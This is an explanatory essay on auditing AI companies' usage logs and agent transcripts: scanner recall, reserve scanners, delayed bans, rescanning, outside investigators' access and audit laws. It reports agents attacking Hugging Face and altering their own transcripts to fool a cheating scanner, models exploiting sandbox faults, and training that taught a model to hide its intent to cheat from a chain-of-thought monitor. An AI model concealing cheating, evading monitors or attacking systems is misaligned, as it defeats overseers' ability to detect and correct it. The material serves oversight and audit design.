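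Sometimes a refusal has no visible effect on the wider operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Almost all of this relies on the companies' own accounts, so *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents Anthropic's findings as allegations. OpenAI is fairly open about what it can't confirm. In its February 2026 report, for example, the main evidence of how much two scams earned is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify.

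Some outside evidence supports the underlying cases. In one, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another, X appears to have suspended a group of accounts independently of OpenAI's findings. This evidence shows that the operations existed, but not that they changed after a ban.

The best outside evidence of a change concerns Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024. When it returned, it generated far fewer images with ChatGPT. VIGINUM, the French agency that studies foreign influence campaigns, found that the operation's overall use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their reports, which suggests that the operators had not simply switched to another company's image tool. They did switch to other companies' tools for video. It is impossible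 to tell whether the bans or the publicity caused the drop in images. If it was the publicity, the operators learned from the reports what to avoid.

The reports also can't show how often users adapt. They leave out users who gave up and users who returned without getting caught, and Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones.

Statistics about banned accounts have a similar weakness. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% of them in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). These actors may have become more common, but their share would also have risen this much if their number stayed constant and Anthropic caught 61% fewer low-risk actors, perhaps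 because low-risk actors had learned to avoid detection. The study also included only accounts with enough detail for a full assessment, and the share of banned accounts that met this standard may have changed too.

### When the audited party is a model

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model in September 2025) reports that the model expressed this suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to the suspicion, the model sometimes behaved worse. The 13% figure is not current, because Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

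Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models attacked real systems partly because they thought the systems were simulated. An auditor can compare transcripts of similar tasks in which the model did and didn't mention a test, without assuming which group will look better. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, which would make the effect of suspicion look smaller than it is.

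Models can respond to an audit that doesn't exist. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the research paper about their test and wrongly concluded that a program would search their transcripts for cheating. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent reason about changing its record, the agent wanted to fool this program, not a human reader. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that agents had altered, apparently only as small tests, though subtler changes could have gone unnoticed. (A hash chain would not have helped if the record was already false when the system stored it.)

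Training can have a much stronger effect than a model's suspicions. Suppose a model in training faces a task that it can't solve honestly. An honest failure earns 0, undetected cheating earns 1 and detected cheating costs 2. The scanner catches 90% of obvious cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, so the average rewards are

| Conduct | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0 |
| Obvious cheating | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7 |
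| Concealed cheating | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.7 |

Training reinforces whatever behavior gets the most reward, which here is concealed cheating. If the model happens to cheat in a way the scanner misses, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, even if it doesn't understand the scanner or intend to deceive anyone.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model stopped writing down its intention but still cheated at a significant rate. An auditor using the same monitor would have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved.

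Anthropic had a milder case in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. A reward meant to encourage honesty had taught the model to add too many disclaimers. The model was also addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

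When Anthropic later added a monitor to its higher-risk training tasks, it modified the monitor so that the model would have no incentive to evade it, but the company doesn't explain how. Discarding every flagged run would not be enough, because the model would still learn from the remaining cheating, which would be mostly concealed. It is safer to repair the task that produced the flagged run. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026, when it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various faults and kept each one out of use until it was fixed.

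### Keeping one scanner in reserve

An auditor can keep a scanner reliable by holding it in reserve and using it only to count cases, with people confirming a sample of its flags. The company would not use this scanner to train models, close accounts or block requests, so users can't learn to evade it from bans, and models can't learn to evade it through training.

The reserve scanner also serves as a check on the everyday scanner. If the everyday scanner's count falls from 8,000 to 4,400 while the reserve scanner's stays near 6,000, misuse has probably not declined. If both counts fall by 45%, either misuse has declined or both scanners are missing the same misuse, so the reserve scanner should not be a near copy of the everyday one.

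The separation is hard to maintain because people will want to act on what the scanner finds. If it finds an attack in progress, the company should stop the attack, even though this gives the attacker a clue about what the scanner detects. The auditor can record each such use and replace the scanner after a set number. Using the scanner to choose between versions of a model also weakens it. A company that trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest flags may be choosing the version that best avoids the scanner.

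The prompt and its test cases should also stay out of the company's training data, and fewer people should have access to them than to the everyday scanner, because models and users can't adapt to a rule they haven't been exposed to.

### Delaying bans

Users can learn from a ban how they were detected. An operator who loses one of 50 accounts an hour after a particular request can guess that the request led to the ban. If the company instead closes all 50 together two weeks later, the operator will find it much harder to work out the cause. Anthropic's practice of acting against all of an organisation's accounts together probably has this advantage too.

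Banning accounts in groups lets harm continue until the next round of bans. Suppose an operator needs three days to return after a ban. If the company bans accounts as soon as it detects them, the operator works out why it was banned and changes its habits, and the scanner takes 40 days to find it again. If the company bans in groups, the operator returns unchanged and the scanner finds it in five days, but the accounts stay open until the next round.

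| Policy | Average wait before a ban | Days active in each cycle | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate bans | None | 40 of 43 | 93% |
| Monthly rounds | 15 days | 20 of 23 | 87% |
| Weekly rounds | 3.5 days | 8.5 of 11.5 | 74% |

Monthly rounds barely help in this example, because the delay cancels most of the benefit of finding the operator sooner. Weekly rounds do better if they conceal the reason equally well. If the operator can still work out the reason, any delay only adds to the harm.

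Delay makes most sense for spam, resale and the copying of models, where another week of activity does limited damage. It is wrong for an attack that already has victims, or for help with a biological weapon. When Anthropic (2025) discovered a cybercrime operation, it banned the accounts immediately and then built a classifier for similar activity. A company can also refuse dangerous requests at once and delay only the bans, though the refusals also reveal some information.

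### Measuring recall again

Confirmed cases of misuse normally feed back into detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a cycle of detecting and investigating misuse, banning the accounts, and using the findings to improve classifiers. This is sensible, but it means the improved classifier is trained mainly on users who got caught. An auditor who also tests it on those cases will overestimate how well it detects misusers who haven't been caught.

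The auditor should therefore remeasure recall on set dates, for example every quarter, using recent cases found without the scanner. Random samples, the second scanner and outside reports can all supply them. If the scanner finds 13 of 30 new cases, its estimated recall is 43%, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 61%. That is enough to show that a scanner once measured at 80% has become much worse. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 cases from each period.

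The old reference set is still worth running because its transcripts don't change, so a drop in recall there means the scanner has changed, perhaps because its developer updated the underlying model. If recall holds steady on the old set but falls on recent cases, the traffic or the users' conduct has changed.

An extra measurement is also useful soon after a large round of bans, a new model release or the publication of a threat report, since each may prompt users to change their habits.

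### Scanning old records with new scanners

Re-scanning stored transcripts is one of the few defences that get stronger with time. A user who breaks the rules in January can adapt only to what they know or guess about January's scanners. If the company keeps the transcript, it can run September's scanner on it, and the user can no longer change the text.

Rescanning old logs with a new scanner can also show why flags fell earlier. In the example, the old scanner's count dropped from 8,000 to 4,400. If the new scanner finds about 9,000 cases in both months, users were hiding their misuse. If it finds 9,000 in the first month and 5,000 in the last, misuse in the log did fall, though some of it may have moved to another company.

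Re-scanning old records also raises the chance of detection. If today's scanner has a 20% chance of catching a violation and next year's has a 60% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 68%, assuming the scanners miss cases independently. This strengthens deterrence for users who know about the re-scans, except those who will have abandoned the account before the later scan.

After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. It found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science,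 but some could also have had harmful uses.

The search covered thirty days, which is also the longest Anthropic usually keeps API text, although the company doesn't say whether that limit determined the length of the search. To re-scan ordinary traffic from further back, auditors need a small random sample kept beyond the normal deletion date. If the company keeps 1% of the example's million monthly transcripts for two years, each month's sample will contain about 100 cases of the misuse, enough for later auditors to measure what share each new scanner would have caught. For misuse that appears once in 100,000 transcripts, the same sample would contain about one case every ten months.

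## Giving outside auditors access and judging their findings

When a company audits its own logs, everyone else has to trust its account of the results, however careful the audit was. An outside auditor is supposed to solve this problem, but the company usually chooses which records the auditor sees, and that choice affects the findings.

Suppose a company's agents completed a million runs last year. Its main product accounted for 900,000 of them, and 90 of those broke a serious rule. An experimental tool accounted for the other 100,000, and 900 of those broke the rule. The true rate is about 0.1%, so an auditor who reads 10,000 runs drawn at random from the whole archive should find about ten cases. If the company instead supplies 10,000 runs from the main product, perhaps because they are easier to export, the auditor should find about one case and report a rate of 0.01%. That is about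 a tenth of the true rate, even if nobody lied and the auditor read every transcript correctly.

### What an outsider has to be able to check

The auditor should first get a list of identifiers for every run and compare its length with an independent count, such as the number of runs in the computing bills. The auditor should draw a random sample from the list only after these steps, because a company that knew which positions the auditor would draw could arrange the list to keep inconvenient runs out of the sample.

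Some of the chosen transcripts will probably be missing. Suppose the auditor asks for 500 and the company can find only 470, of which 5 show the behaviour. That is 1.1% of the transcripts delivered, but the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the missing 30 show it, to 7%, if all of them do. The auditor should report that range and refuse replacements, because what happened in the missing transcripts may be related to why they are missing.

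The auditor also needs to run the company's scanners, including on planted cases that the company has never seen. The company's own recall figure is hard to interpret if outsiders don't know which cases the company tested.

Auditors can interview staff to learn what isn't in the logs. An engineer may know that a team kept its records somewhere else, or why someone dismissed an alert. Staff need permission to discuss confidential matters, and they will probably say more if no manager is in the room.

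The last question is who may redact the report. Companies have legitimate secrets, and details of a security hole could help attackers. But a company that can remove any passage can also remove evidence against itself. The auditor should at least be free to say where the company made cuts and whether they affect the conclusions.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of these conditions in practice. On 29 July 2026, the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, how the behaviour arose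 in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the three investigators back twice after their draft reports raised questions about the data:

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | By searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain |
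| 5–6 August | The same set | The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the set |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, overlapping with the first set | By searching for mentions of the agents' main message board |

The first set was selected for signs of intrusion, so it could have given a misleading picture of how the agents behaved. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, but in the first set the share could be close to 100%. An investigator would have had trouble finding agents in it that used the board but stayed out of the attack. The later set was selected by a much simpler rule, which made it easier to judge what the rule would miss.

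Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent action that produced each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the dataset held only a bit over 90% of that activity.

A hundred messages is a small sample for such a claim. If the investigators traced all 100, the usual one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents would still be about 3%. With two failures, it would be about 6%. The check also starts from messages on the main board, so it can't reveal an agent that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators did find some communication on other services, and their scans suggested that it was a small minority. But OpenAI had selected most of the scanned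 transcripts because they mentioned the board.

OpenAI's copy of the storage area behind the board contained about 20 million entries. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the agents' usual marker, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. To look for messages outside this set, they examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication. OpenAI had made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

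Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were three million tokens, one transcript would be about 2.2 million words and take about 150 hours to read. Reading all 1,300 would take one person almost a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for other analysis.

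These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues write that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

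The access fell well short of what METR had asked for the day before the agreement, in proposals that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises:

| Access METR wanted for such investigations | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the internal model behind the other 95% |
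| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to run classifiers over training data | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the internal model. This may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model with altered evidence, which Anthropic had done when it studied its own incidents.

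### Is an investigation on these terms independent?

Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, especially since the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after the period under review. They also objected that OpenAI controlled the redactions, the computing credits and whether the team would be invited back. Some contrasted this with air accident investigations, where investigators don't need the airline's permission.

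OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from the models' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say in their opening statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

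In its defence, METR says that harsh treatment could discourage companies from inviting anyone in next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from the API credits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly acknowledges that, in an earlier project, the need for good relationships led METR to offer companies a "silent exit" option. Such an option can skew the published results if the companies with the most to hide are the ones that leave.

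The criticism of the scope seems stronger than the criticism of the findings. The report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly joining an attack, an account that a company would be unlikely to choose for itself. Hugging Face's records also support the attack's end date. But the report is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work or that its response was adequate, because the investigators had agreed not to examine either.

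A month later, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, argued for publishing more in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Writing in a personal capacity, she said it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims. Companies rarely make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. If auditors have to use their own judgement, other experts need to see the evidence behind it.

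### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is more generous. The initial eight weeks can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could look for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Anthropic published these terms itself, and METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

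METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that it is separate from the incident investigation. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Together with a review from October, it shows why the number of redactions is a poor guide to the quality of an audit:

| | October review of a risk report | November assessment of research speed |
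|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers had seen only a document that Anthropic wrote, so Anthropic had little reason to redact anything. The more heavily redacted assessment relied on much better evidence.

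Readers still can't check most of that evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and increase the risks that worried METR.

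That is a reasonable argument for keeping some details from the public, but not for keeping them from a second auditor. A company could let another organisation examine the unredacted evidence in confidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers could then compare two judgements, even without seeing the evidence.

### Employee-like access and its limits

In October, Anthropic went further and began embedding a METR team in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't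 veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

However, the team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It may be able to audit how Anthropic's own agents behave, but it can't read customers' transcripts to check a figure such as Anthropic's 0.076% rate of severe potential to distort beliefs. An outsider would need a separate arrangement for that, perhaps one in which Anthropic's authorised reviewers label a random sample that the outsider draws.

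Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators, so a critic whom neither trusts may never get access.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

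Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which has to be checked against usage logs. The announced access includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, but Apollo would also need unflagged runs or planted cases to judge how many attempts the monitors missed.

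Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that is useful because it may contradict the official account. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

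### Access by court order

A court can order a company to hand over its logs. The main example is the copyright lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which was later combined with cases from other publishers and authors. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work and whether people used it instead of reading the news.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. The publishers feared that the logs most useful to them were disappearing, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might well delete the conversation. OpenAI replied that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations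 ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

The two sides then argued about a sample. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and stripped of identifying details. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' works. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that the people who wrote them deserved privacy.

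According to OpenAI, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations would be relevant. But if the publishers had received only those, they could not have measured what the search missed. A search for sentences from an article would find exact copies but probably miss close paraphrases. The other conversations also matter for studying how people use ChatGPT in general, because they show how much of that use involves news.

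On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations without any copied text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, and that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a protective order restricting who could see the logs were enough to protect users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The rulings did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed anyone's copyright.

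A sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to find quite rare behaviour. If the publishers' experts recognised every case and found none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 6.7 million conversations for that period. But de-identification can interfere with such a search. For example, a program that removes people's names might remove the byline from a copied article, so the experts should know exactly what it changes.

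Litigation is a poor substitute for a regular audit. More than two years passed between the first complaint and Judge Stein's ruling, and a protective order can keep the public from learning what the logs contain. The plaintiffs also look for evidence that helps their case, so they have no reason to measure how often ChatGPT encourages a delusion, even if the sample would allow it.

### What audit laws reach

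A law can require an audit without giving the auditor any right to usage logs. Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits of AI developers. The reach of any such law depends on what the auditor must examine. If the auditor must check whether a company follows its published safety plan, the auditor needs logs only where the company has made a promise about them in the plan. An auditor would be justified in requesting the list of runs and a random sample if the company promised to monitor all internal agents, but might need only a copy of the monitoring policy if the company promised just to have one.

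California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register in which AI auditors enrol and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The register could help a company or regulator avoid an auditor with a bad record, but it wouldn't give auditors access to any company's logs.

The European Commission has stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models, and has been able to use them since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a provider's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to include usage logs in some cases, though it doesn't mention them. For example, the Commission might ask for logs to check whether a provider of one of the most capable models had properly reported a serious incident.

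Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. With this access, the experts could test how the model behaves now, which is different from reading what it did for users in the past. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

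Even with these powers, an investigator can't recover deleted text. The powers are separate from the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, so a chatbot provider that deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days may have nothing left by the time an investigator asks. A court can stop deletion for one lawsuit, as it did with the preservation order against OpenAI, but that order required the company to keep millions of people's conversations indefinitely. A regulator that expects to need logs could do less damage by requiring providers in advance to keep a small random sample.

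### What a sound audit report states

A reader who has no access to the logs can judge an audit only from its report. Suppose an auditor searched six months of a company's internal agent runs for serious misconduct. The report could contain these statements:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | The company listed 40 million runs from January to June. Its computing bills imply 42 million. |
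| Exclusions | About 1.5 million runs took place at outside partners. Nobody could account for the other 500,000. |
| Sampling | The auditor drew 5,000 runs at random from the list. The company could not supply 40 of them. |
| Recall | The scanner found 45 of 50 planted cases, or 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. |
| Cases found | The scanner searched all 40 million runs, and people confirmed three cases of stolen passwords. |
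| Searched for and not found | Nobody found an agent that had disabled a monitor. The search used commands and tool results, but no network records. |
| Redactions | The company removed two passages. One described the planted cases, so readers can't judge how difficult they were. |

The statement about disabled monitors should be accompanied by the scanner's recall. If one such case existed and resembled the planted ones, the scanner had about a 10% chance of missing it, perhaps as high as 21%. If the case left evidence only in the network records, the scanner would almost certainly have missed it. The random sample is far too small to rule out a single case.

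Auditors should also report who set the audit's scope, who paid for it, and whether the company supplied the model that read the transcripts. For each redaction, they should explain which conclusion it affects. "The company removed some confidential details" is too vague, because the details could be a server's name or the only evidence that the scanner works.

Most people will read only the summary, so it needs the same care as the body. In the example, the auditor could report there that it found three cases in 40 million internal runs and that about 2 million more runs were missing from the archive. Because the auditor didn't examine customer traffic, it could not conclude that the company's models are safe for customers. The contract should let the auditor publicly correct the company if it makes that claim in a press release.
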